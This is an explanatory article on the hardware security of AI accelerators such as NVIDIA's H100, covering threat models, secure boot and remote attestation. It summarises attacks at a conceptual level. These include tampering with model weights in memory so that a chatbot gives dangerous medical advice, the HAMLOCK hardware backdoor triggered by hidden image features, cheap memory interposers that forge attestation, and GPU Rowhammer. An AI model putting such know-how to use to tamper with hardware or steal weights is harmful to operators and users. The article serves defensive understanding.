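# Hardware security of AI accelerator chips: protection against tampering and intrusion, and its place in chip design

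## What is an AI accelerator, and what in it needs protecting?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The two best-known kinds are the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Companies use accelerators to train models and to run them. Hardware security for such a chip concerns who can read what it holds, who can change what it computes, and how a distant customer can tell a genuine chip from a fake.

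Most of an AI accelerator's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To answer a question, the chip multiplies the weights by other numbers that represent the question. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online guide to running large models, describes a TPU as little more than a core for multiplying matrices with a stack of fast memory attached. That memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits in the same package as the processor. Data-centre GPUs are more varied inside, but they also pair many arithmetic units with HBM.

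An accelerator works as part of a server, called the host, which has its own central processing unit (CPU), memory, firmware and operating system.

### One request, from the host and back

A user's question reaches the host over the network. The CPU turns the text into numbers and stores them in the host's memory. The driver, the host software that operates the accelerator, then has them copied to the accelerator's HBM over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its attached devices. On the TPU v4, PCIe carries 16 gigabytes a second each way, while the HBM carries close to a hundred times as much. Operators therefore have good reason to load the weights once, leave them in HBM and send only questions and answers over PCIe.

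The chip moves chunks of the weights and input from HBM into a much smaller memory beside its arithmetic units, computes on them, and writes the results back to HBM. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for every piece the chips read all the weights again. *How to Think About TPUs* gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights of two bytes each, which takes up 400 gigabytes. Spread over 32 TPU v4 chips, that is 12.5 gigabytes per chip, which takes about 10 milliseconds to read. So the weights stay in HBM for as long as the service runs, and the chip must be able to use them at full speed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the security of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, points out that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory when they are used.

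Four hundred gigabytes is more than one chip holds, since even NVIDIA's recent Rubin GPU has at most 288 gigabytes of HBM. Large models are therefore split across many accelerators, which pass intermediate results to each other over direct links. A TPU has such links to its four or six nearest neighbours, and the traffic on them bypasses the hosts. NVIDIA's equivalent, NVLink, joins 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack and gives each of them 3.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. In these racks, the host's CPU, NVIDIA's Vera, connects to the GPU over a faster link called NVLink-C2C, and programs can treat the memory of both as a single pool. When the answer is complete, it goes back to the host, which turns the numbers into text.

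Small control processors, separate from the arithmetic units, determine which software the chip starts with and who may read its memory. Gu and colleagues describe three on the H100 that matter for security. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signatures on other processors' firmware, the GPU System Processor sets up the chip and manages its resources, and SEC2 decrypts incoming data and wipes memory after use. NVIDIA documents little of this, so the researchers pieced it together from driver code, intercepted traffic and patents. The available evidence conflicts on some points. For example, according to an NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor attests to the chip's identity, but according to the patents, SEC2 does.

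Firmware is the software these control processors run. Some of the H100's firmware comes bundled with the driver, which places it in ordinary host memory before the chip copies it in. Anyone who controls the host can access the firmware before the chip does, so the chip has to check it. Fuses are bits on the chip that the factory can write only once. One set on the H100 holds a secret key that is different in every chip and that, according to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read.

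The server contains another small computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), with its own network connection. Technicians use it to update firmware, read temperatures and cut the power remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) warn in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the effects can be catastrophic if an attacker gains access to it.

### What there is to lose

The weights are often the most expensive thing on the chip. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), a survey led from MIT, Lee, Ashok and colleagues note that a developer may have used proprietary data, large amounts of computing and custom training methods to produce them, and that a thief who obtains them has a working copy of the model. The thief could also alter or remove the model's safety behaviour. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who holds the weights can do this, as Help Net Security's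 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) recounts. Their guidance is about weights that developers publish for anyone to download, but the same would apply to stolen weights.

Users' data passes through every part of the system. If a hospital sends scans to a rented accelerator and an employee of the cloud company copies them on the way, patients lose their privacy and the hospital may have broken the law.

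Correct results are worth protecting even where nothing is secret. The security firm Eclypsium tampered with a model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA system, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the attack took less than a minute and the user would not have noticed it. The attacker needed access to the server's BMC or its data processing unit, a separate chip that handles networking and storage, and certain security settings had to be off. NVIDIA replied that strong controls on memory access block this attack.

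A chip uses secret device keys to prove that it is genuine. Someone who copied the key from one H100 could build an imitation, perhaps entirely in software, that signs statements as if it were the real chip. A customer who checked the signature would then send data to an unprotected machine. A flaw elsewhere in the hardware can also expose customers' data. The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found such a flaw in AMD's EPYC server processors. It could let a malicious cloud provider read customers' encrypted memory and forge proofs that the hardware is genuine. AMD has issued patches.

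The last things to protect are the limits a maker sets on a product's features. A maker may sell one chip design as several products and use fuses or firmware to switch off parts of the cheaper ones. A buyer who switches those parts back on gets the more expensive product at the lower price. Other limits protect the customer. When an NVIDIA GPU runs in its confidential mode, it closes a debugging port and turns off its performance counters, because an observer could use those counters to infer what a program is doing.

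Security engineers sort such losses by the property that failed. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data, and it failed when the weights were stolen and the scans were copied. Integrity means nobody can alter data or computation unnoticed, and it failed in the case of the advice about chest pain. Availability means the system works when its authorized users need it. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers with an NVIDIA monitoring tool open to the internet. A flaw in the tool let a stranger crash it without logging in and possibly slow the AI work on the same machine, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*. NVIDIA has released a fix.

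Freshness is easier to overlook than the other three. It is the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. Suppose a server keeps an encrypted list of customers whose access it has withdrawn. An attacker who cannot decrypt the list or forge a new one saves a copy on Monday. On Tuesday the server adds a name, and on Wednesday the attacker puts Monday's copy back. The old list decrypts without error because the server wrote it, and the customer added on Tuesday can get in again. In a replay attack, the attacker does the same with messages, recording a valid one and sending it again.

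### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Accelerators mostly use symmetric encryption, in which both sides hold the same key. In their confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their traffic using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The sender also uses an initialization vector, a number that changes with every message, so that identical messages look different once encrypted. AES-GCM adds a short authentication tag, which the sender computes from the key and the encrypted data. The receiver computes the tag again, and if the two differ, the message has been changed on the way. The check also stops replays, in which an attacker resends an old message, provided that the receiver keeps its own count of messages and derives the initialization vector from it. The old message was encrypted with an earlier number, so it fails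 the check.

The two sides still have to agree on a key while an attacker may be listening, so they use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received. Both arrive at the same key, but a listener who saw both values cannot feasibly work it out. The two sides also need hashes and signatures to verify who is at the other end, because the exchange cannot do this.

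A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash. This makes it easy to check whether a chip runs the expected firmware by comparing the hash of what it loaded with the hash of the version the maker released. The report an H100 produces about its own state has room for 64 such hashes.

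A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A chipmaker signs the hash of its firmware, and the chip verifies the signature before running the firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur also call the AES-GCM authentication tag a digital signature, but this is loose usage because both sides hold the key used to make the tag. Either side could have made it, so the tag cannot prove to a third party which one did.

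To trust a public key, a customer needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner, such as an individual GPU. The signer's key may also need a certificate, and so on up a chain that ends at a key the customer already trusts, usually the GPU maker's.

Signatures work for weights as well as firmware. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to use them to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer published, since tests of a model's behavior cannot establish where it came from. A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still contain mistakes. The freshness problem also applies to software. Old firmware with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so an attacker may try to reinstall it, and a chip that checks only signatures would accept it.

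### Where an attacker stands

What an attacker can do depends mostly on the access they start with, and four positions cover nearly all the attacks on accelerators.

The weakest position an attacker can hold is that of another program on the chip. Cloud companies rent hardware to people they cannot vet, and some let several customers' programs share one accelerator. The attacker's program has only an ordinary user's permissions, but it shares memory and other circuits with the other programs. The attacker may be able to infer something about them from how long the program's own operations take, or use it to disturb memory it has no right to access. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers disturbed memory in this way with an attack they named GPUThor. They accessed some rows of memory so often that bits flipped in adjacent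 rows, and used this to gain full control of the host. They showed this on four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, so it does not establish that the attack would work on data-centre chips with HBM, a different type of memory.

Whoever controls the host is far more powerful. This may be the server's owner, an administrator at a cloud company, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system or the BMC. They can read the host's memory, watch and alter PCIe traffic, and try to load their own firmware. On a GPU in its normal mode, they can also read the GPU's memory and change its settings directly. When a customer rents accelerators, the provider always has this level of control.

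Someone with physical access to the hardware can record everything that crosses PCIe, using the same analysers that engineers routinely use. Ordinary memory modules keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, long enough for an attacker to move the modules to another machine and read the data. Lee and colleagues also describe attackers who measure a chip's power use to work out what data it is processing, or who disturb its voltage or clock to cause errors. HBM is harder to attack than separate memory modules because its connections run inside the package. Reaching them means opening the package, which has a high chance of destroying the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

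An insider in design or manufacture can tamper with a chip before it is sold. Chip companies buy blocks of circuitry from other firms and usually have a separate company manufacture the chip, so many people have the chance to add something. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack developed by researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida and aimed at chips for phones, cars and similar devices. The researchers altered at most three neurons of an image-recognition model and added two small circuits to the chip. One circuit monitors those neurons for a trigger hidden in the picture, and the other then forces a wrong answer. The simplest version worked on every picture with the trigger. Without the malicious chip, the altered model got such pictures wrong less than one per cent of the time, so inspecting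 the software alone did not reveal the attack.

A single attacker may have several of these kinds of access or move from one to the next. A data-centre technician may administer a server and also be able to open it. GPUThor begins with an ordinary program and ends with control of the host. Lee and colleagues also cite attacks in which software read a processor's built-in power monitor, remotely obtaining the kind of measurement that otherwise requires a probe.

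## Which attacks do designers plan for, and which do they leave out?

A threat model is a designer's statement of which attackers and attacks a product must withstand and which it need not. Published threat models for data-centre hardware largely agree that an attacker who controls the host's software should still be unable to read or alter a customer's work. They differ on which physical attacks to cover, and some of the attacks they leave out are cheap to carry out.

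Most of these statements concern confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, can normally read all of them. In confidential computing, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor's access to it. The protected region is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed report that lets the customer check remotely that the hardware is genuine and what firmware it runs. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on GPUs with the H100, and it works only with a CPU that also supports it.

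### NVIDIA's list

Nertney and Mandakolathur name five kinds of attack that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs should withstand in confidential mode: software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, the reinstallation of old software, and the replay of old data. They exclude denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". Both lists are the same as in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), which covered the first GPU with a confidential mode.

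Gu and colleagues describe the attacker in more detail. The attacker can do anything that someone who controls the host can do, including altering PCIe traffic and loading other firmware onto the GPU. They may also reassign the GPU from one customer's virtual machine to another, or remove it from the server. The only thing they must not control is the customer's own virtual machine. It holds the data before the GPU does and can fully configure the GPU, so an intruder there doesn't need to attack the chip.

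Designers leave out denial of service because the host's owner can always refuse to run a virtual machine or cut the power, and encryption cannot prevent that. However, NVIDIA works with cloud companies to stop a malicious customer from leaving a GPU unusable for the next customer. Cutting the power also gives the owner no data, since the keys disappear when the GPU resets.

The line between basic and sophisticated physical attacks is less clear. NVIDIA's example of a basic attack is an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker places between a component and its socket to read or alter the traffic. NVIDIA says it aims to prevent interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory (the host's ordinary memory modules) from leaking data or code. Opening the package to reach the HBM counts as sophisticated. Other attacks, such as disturbing the chip's supply voltage, fall between these two, and it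 is unclear from NVIDIA's lists whether they count as basic or sophisticated.

### AMD, Intel and Amazon

AMD (2020) published a comparable statement for SEV-SNP, the confidential-computing feature of its server CPUs. The customer has to trust AMD's chip, the security processor inside it and the customer's own virtual machine. AMD assumes everything else is malicious and may be working together, including the hypervisor, other virtual machines and any device on PCIe. Earlier versions of the feature assumed the hypervisor had bugs but was not malicious.

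AMD covers cold-boot attacks, in which someone reads memory chips after the power is off. It excludes attacks on the memory connection while the machine is running, reasoning that they are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources. It also excludes several side channels, which are leaks through timing or shared resources, and leaves programmers to write sensitive code that avoids them.

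Intel's position dates from a 2021 paper, which its engineers republished in 2025 as *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues). SGX protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The server version protects confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attackers. It protects only confidentiality against an attacker with hardware access, and only if that attacker sees the encrypted data once and cannot watch it change.

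NVIDIA aims to stop interposers on DDR memory, but that memory belongs to the host, and NVIDIA relies on the CPU maker to protect it. AMD and Intel do not promise to block interposers on a running machine. A customer who read only NVIDIA's goals would therefore expect more protection than the complete server can provide. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used an interposer to extract a secret attestation key from an Intel server. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running the work with no protection.

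Amazon designs its own accelerators, called Trainium, and rents them out in its cloud. The servers use Nitro, a set of Amazon chips and software that manages virtual machines, storage and networking. In its white paper on Nitro's security design, Amazon promises that no one, including its own staff, has any mechanism to log in to these servers or read customers' memory. The promise is about the people who operate the servers. Amazon designs the hardware, runs it and guards the building, so a customer who doubts Amazon has no separate chipmaker to rely on.

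### Why leave physical attacks out?

Designers leave out some attacks in large part because the defenses slow the chip, and Intel has documented this tradeoff best. The first SGX chips, made for personal computers, kept a tree of counters and checks over the protected memory so that the processor could detect whether someone had altered the memory or put back an old copy. Each extra level of the tree covers eight times as much memory, but it also gives the processor more to fetch whenever it uses that memory. Cloud customers wanted to protect whole applications, so Intel removed the tree from its server chips, leaving only a small delay for encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, this raised the capacity from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

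Intel kept a lower-overhead check against software attacks. Server memory has extra bits for error-correcting code (ECC), which the hardware uses to repair flipped bits. Intel used one of these extra bits to record whether SGX had written a given piece of memory. If malicious software overwrites protected data through a second address, the processor detects that the bit is wrong and disables SGX.

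The same trade-off would be harsher on an accelerator, where any integrity data would take up memory bandwidth needed for the weights. NVIDIA relies on the package rather than encryption to protect data in HBM. Lee and colleagues note that some GPU threat models treat HBM as if it were part of the chip.

Heat would also make a data-centre GPU much harder to seal inside a protective enclosure than the small tamper-resistant computers in which banks keep their keys. The GPU gives off hundreds of watts and needs a heat sink or liquid cooling pressed against it.

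Finally, chipmakers expect data centres to guard the hardware. Data centres restrict entry and vet their technicians, so a chipmaker can reasonably see little point in paying to duplicate that protection. This works as long as the customer trusts the data centre's operator.

### The dispute over who holds the machine

Companies buy confidential computing largely so that they do not have to trust the server's owner, who can open the machine. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) grants that the attacks require physical access, but argues that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to withstand an attacker who has it. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop one of the attacks, names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker might reach a server.

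The objection is strongest for machines outside data centres, because the person with the most motive to attack such a machine may have it at home. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is.

The equipment for these attacks also costs far less than the exclusions suggest. Earlier research put the cost of a memory interposer setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The Battering RAM attack needs less than $50 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025), and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop uses a board costing under $200. These attacks also require control of the host's software, but the server's owner already has that. AMD argued in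 2020 that such attacks take significant resources, but they no longer take much money.

The vendors have mostly stood by their decisions about which attacks to cover. Intel answered two of the attacks by pointing to its 2021 paper, and does not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It advises customers to find out how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional integrity check that adds protection against Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), after the attack of that name extended the problem to newer DDR5 memory. AMD also declined to act in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

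Yet AMD sometimes fixes flaws it calls out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on the security processor that requires physical access. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but still released updates. Whether a flaw can be repaired seems to matter as much as whether it is officially in scope. Firmware can be replaced, but Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its existing CPUs, according to Chuang and colleagues. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also ruled out a software or firmware fix.

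How much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on whom the customer fears. It matters little to someone worried about hackers or a remote administrator at a large cloud company, since neither can touch the server. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. For a customer who fears the provider itself, or rents from a stranger, the critics are right that attestation is not enough. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that sensitive AI work can run securely "even in shared or cloud environments". That is a fair description of the protection against the host's software, but protection against someone with physical access to the server depends on the site's guards.

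Some blockchain projects have responded by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only particular CPUs known to be in secure buildings. This provides much of the missing protection, but it requires trusting the building's operator again.

### Ranking attacks and attackers

Lee and colleagues sort hardware attacks by how much of the hardware the user can trust. In the first group, the accelerator itself is sound, but the attacker can reach the memory and connections outside it. The second group covers attacks on the chip itself, such as measuring its power use or disturbing its clock. The third covers hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in the chip during design or manufacture.

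Vendors encrypt much of what leaves the chip but promise less protection on the chip itself. There they close some leaks, such as those through NVIDIA's performance counters, and exclude others from their promises. Gu and colleagues cite studies of cache leaks, electromagnetic leaks and weak isolation between the partitions of a shared NVIDIA GPU. Most of these studies assume that the attacker can already run programs on the victim's GPU. Vendors' promises don't cover Trojans at all, because every check a customer can make relies on the maker's hardware being trustworthy.

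The grouping does not show how close an attacker has to be. Rowhammer attacks such as GPUThor flip bits in memory outside the processor, but an ordinary program can carry them out.

A ranking from RAND, an American research institute, starts from the attacker instead. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five security levels for AI developers. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers of that rank from stealing its weights:

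- **Level 1:** an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
- **Level 2:** a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- **Level 3:** criminal groups and insiders, comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by leading state agencies, with about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million.
- **Level 5:** the top priorities of the most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

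The levels describe a whole organisation, including its staff and buildings, so no chip has a security level by itself. This is also why the price of an attack can mislead about who could carry it out. An amateur could afford the equipment for TEE.fail, but if the server is in a guarded data centre, the attacker would still have to reach it, so the attack is better suited to an insider.

The table below compares the main classes of attack. Costs are for equipment only and leave out the skill and time needed.

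| Attack class | Access needed | Rough cost | Shown on a data-centre accelerator? | In vendors' scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or altering data through the host | Control of the host or its BMC | No special equipment | Yes, on an NVIDIA system with some protections off | Yes |
| Host refuses service | Control of the host | None | Needs no demonstration | No |
| Recording PCIe traffic | Physical access to the server | A commercial bus analyser | Shown on GPU systems without encrypted links | Yes for NVIDIA |
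| Interposer on host memory | Control of the host and brief physical access | Under $50 to about $1,000 | Indirectly: it defeated NVIDIA's attestation through the CPU | NVIDIA aims to stop it; AMD and Intel exclude it |
| Cold boot | Physical access to memory modules | Not established | Shown on ordinary memory, not HBM | Yes for AMD; NVIDIA wipes GPU memory at reset |
| Rowhammer | An ordinary program on the GPU | No special equipment | GPUThor worked on workstation cards without HBM | NVIDIA covers software attacks but does not name it |
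| Side channels | A program on the same chip, control of the host, or a probe | From nothing to laboratory equipment | Yes, between partitions of one GPU | Partly |
| Disturbing voltage or clock | Usually the chip in hand | Not established for these chips | Shown mainly on other kinds of chip | Unclear for NVIDIA |
| Opening the package to probe HBM | The chip in hand and a laboratory | High, with a likely loss of the chip | Not established; probing has worked on other chips | No |
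| Hardware Trojan | A role in design or manufacture | Not established | Shown in research on chips for phones and cars | No; the maker's hardware counts as trusted |

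## How does an accelerator start up safely and prove what it is running?

An accelerator starts from a small program fixed in its circuits, which checks the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on until the chip is ready for work. The chip also records what it loads and can sign those records so a customer can check them remotely. The chip's other protections depend on this start-up, because an attacker who could load their own firmware could turn those protections off.

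### Root of trust, secure boot and measured boot

The root of trust is the part of the hardware whose correctness everything else relies on. It usually consists of a read-only program called the boot ROM and a secret key held in fuses. Nothing on the chip checks the root of trust, so designers try to keep it small enough to examine thoroughly. No update can replace the boot ROM, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip does.

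In secure boot, each stage verifies the maker's signature on the next one and stops if the check fails. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware in NVIDIA's GPUs also prevents anyone from changing the firmware between loading and the next reset. Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so the chip must also check whether the maker has withdrawn it. According to Nertney, NVIDIA added a separate microcontroller for this check in the Ampere generation, which preceded the H100.

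Measured boot keeps a record instead of blocking anything. Before a stage runs, the stage before it computes its hash and adds that hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

If an attacker gets malicious code to run as the third stage, the second stage will already have added that code's hash to the register, and the attacker cannot in practice find an input that restores the expected value. Anyone who knows which firmware should have run can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

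With secure boot, the maker decides what may run. Measured boot lets the customer apply stricter rules, such as refusing a version that the maker still allows. The H100 does both. NVIDIA lists measured boot and an on-GPU root of trust among the features introduced with Hopper, the H100's generation.

### How the H100 boots

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the H100's start-up by watching the driver bring up the chip. They took the overall order from an NVIDIA engineer, who wrote on the company's developer forum that an external root of trust starts first, if the board has one, followed by the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and finally SEC2.

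The external root of trust is a separate controller made by Microchip. It checks the FSP's firmware, and the FSP's own boot ROM checks the same firmware again. Once the FSP is running, it can start the GSP, whose firmware comes in two parts, a first stage and a main program called the resource manager:

1. The driver unpacks both parts into unprotected host memory.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the first stage, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
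3. The FSP copies the first stage, checks its signature and allows it to run.
4. The first stage sets aside some GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it and checks that as well.
5. The GSP starts running the resource manager.

In steps 3 and 4, the firmware is copied before it is checked. If the chip checked the firmware in host memory, an attacker could replace the firmware after the check but before it ran.

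Less is known about SEC2. According to the forum post, the GSP starts it, but the researchers could not observe this because it happens inside the chip. On the H100, SEC2 starts last and does not appear to check any further firmware. It later verifies commands and data arriving from the CPU. The driver code suggests that from the next generation, Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP, so newer chips may not follow the H100's order.

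### The firewall on the control registers

The host's owner chooses whether a GPU runs in confidential mode. The setting takes effect only when the GPU resets. During that reset, its firmware sets up a firewall against the host.

The firewall mainly restricts the host's access to control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures the GPU and reads its status. In normal mode, the host reaches these registers through a 16-megabyte range of PCIe addresses. In confidential mode, the firewall hides most of them and also blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory.

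Gu and colleagues tested this by acting as an attacker on the host. Their program read the whole range in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads, with the protection off and then on.

| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78% figure is less informative than it looks, because about 92% of the fields returned only a zero or an error even with the firewall off. A more useful measure is the number of fields that returned a nonzero value, which fell from about 333,000 without the firewall to 1,042 with it, a reduction of 99.7%.

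NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can still manage the GPU, but it has not documented what each one does. The 1,042 fields may hold nothing more sensitive than a temperature, or some may reveal something about the customer's work to an attacker. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the fields are for and why the host needs them. The scan only read the registers, so it did not test whether the host can change any of them.

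### One attestation, step by step

The host's owner chooses the mode, so a customer needs evidence that the protection is on. A company that wants to run its model on a rented H100 can send the weights encrypted and keep the decryption key on its own computers until the GPU passes attestation. NVIDIA's documentation describes attestation as a check that comes before the release of secrets.

The evidence depends on two keys. The first, the identity key, is the private key in the H100's fuses. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture, but customers have to trust that it does. At each full reset, the chip derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and hashes of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The attestation key signs the reports, and the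 identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The program that checks the evidence, called the verifier, can run inside the customer's virtual machine or as an online service. It works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU. The GPU has to include this number in its signed report, which prevents replays.
2. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the identity key, and the driver supplies NVIDIA's provisioner, model and root certificates. The root certificate, at the top of the chain, signs itself. Anyone can make such a certificate, so the verifier discards the one from the driver and uses its own copy.
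3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If a chip's key leaked, NVIDIA could revoke that chip's certificate and the attestation would fail here.
4. It checks the report's signature with the public attestation key. The report's 64 measurement records cover firmware and configuration, and a separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions.
5. It uses those versions to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board. These files have their own signatures and certificates, which the verifier also checks.
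6. It compares the measurements with the reference values. If they all match, the customer's virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready and start using it.

NVIDIA's online verifier returns its result as a signed token with an expiry time. It can also apply a policy that accepts particular mismatches when the owner knows the reason for them. A site without an internet connection can run the checks locally, but its list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

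### What a pass proves

Passing attestation shows that a chip with an NVIDIA-certified key signed a fresh report, that NVIDIA had not revoked the key, and that the measured firmware was a version NVIDIA had released. This assumes that nobody has copied the key out of the chip.

If the firmware still has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it after start-up without changing the hashes that the chip has already recorded. NVIDIA also measures only selected registers, because producing reference values for the GPU's entire state would be impractical.

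Passing GPU attestation does not show that the driver is sound, although the report identifies the driver's version and contains hashes of firmware the driver loaded. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, explains that a malicious driver could load the correct firmware and then interfere with the key exchange between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver runs on the CPU, so the customer has to check it through the CPU's attestation.

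The customer therefore needs two attestations and a way to connect them. An Intel service was supposed to combine them but did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS connected them by hand. The virtual machine created a certificate for its network connection and placed the certificate's hash in the CPU's report. The client then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection that used the same certificate, which showed that the reply came from the virtual machine the client had just checked. This works only if the CPU's report is genuine, and the TEE.fail attack made it possible to forge one.

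Attestation also leaves the customer dependent on the vendors. NVIDIA runs the services that provide revocation status and reference values. According to CENSUS, Intel could re-sign an altered CPU report without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. A more ordinary risk is that a customer accepts an online service's result without comparing it with the original report, and so trusts the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug during its tests that showed how this could go wrong, and reported it to Intel.

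### Open designs: DICE, Caliptra and OpenTitan

The H100 derives its attestation key in much the same way as DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a published standard for giving a chip an identity that depends on its firmware. DICE begins with a secret unique to the chip and derives a new secret for every stage of the boot:

secret for stage 1 = F(chip's secret, hash of stage 1)

secret for stage 2 = F(secret for stage 1, hash of stage 2)

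F is a one-way function, so a stage cannot compute an earlier secret from its own. Each stage erases or locks away its secret before the next begins. An attacker who takes over stage 2 may get that stage's secret, but cannot get the chip's original secret. Once the maker fixes the flaw, the new firmware has a different hash and therefore a different secret. The attacker can then use the stolen secret only to imitate the old version, which a careful verifier will reject.

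Caliptra is a complete root of trust with circuit code and firmware that anyone can read, whereas DICE is a method that any company can build into a closed design. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project in 2022, and Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presented it as a reusable block for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance, which now hosts the project, shows how Caliptra fits into a larger chip in its presentation *Caliptra* (2025). Caliptra starts at the same time as the chip's own boot processor and uses DICE to create the chip's identity. The boot processor then sends it measurements to record. Version 2.0 added a second controller for the chipmaker's own firmware, so companies can build a full root of trust around Caliptra.

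OpenTitan is another open root of trust, hosted by the British non-profit company lowRISC. One version, Earl Grey, is a separate chip that Chromebooks use. Another, Darjeeling, is a block for building into server chips. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) says that Darjeeling is already in commercial use but does not name any accelerator.

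Caliptra's use in accelerators is also poorly documented, even though its founders include AMD and NVIDIA, the best-known makers of data-centre GPUs. The H100 uses NVIDIA's own security processors. AMD's July 2026 white paper on its MI455X GPU describes an on-chip root of trust and support for SPDM, the standard messages the H100 also uses to set up its secure session, but does not mention Caliptra. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells components for Caliptra chips, names server-management chips from ASPEED and refers to memory and networking products. AMD or NVIDIA may use parts of Caliptra without saying so, but a customer cannot assume that they do.

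The circuit is probably too small to be what holds them back. Microsoft puts the complete Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, a common rule of thumb, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or 0.002% of the 320 billion in the MI455X. Caliptra's memory would add to this.

An open specification does not by itself get a chip certified or into production, according to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*. Rambus sells a block that sits beside an unmodified Caliptra core and adds a secure processor, protected storage and defences against physical attacks. A buyer of a chip with this block could inspect the Caliptra core but not necessarily the parts around it.

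### Should the firmware be open?

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and its attestation tools, but most of the firmware inside the GPU remains closed. Critics argue that this limits the value of attestation. A matching hash shows that the chip runs the file NVIDIA released, but a customer who cannot read the source code has to trust NVIDIA about what the file does.

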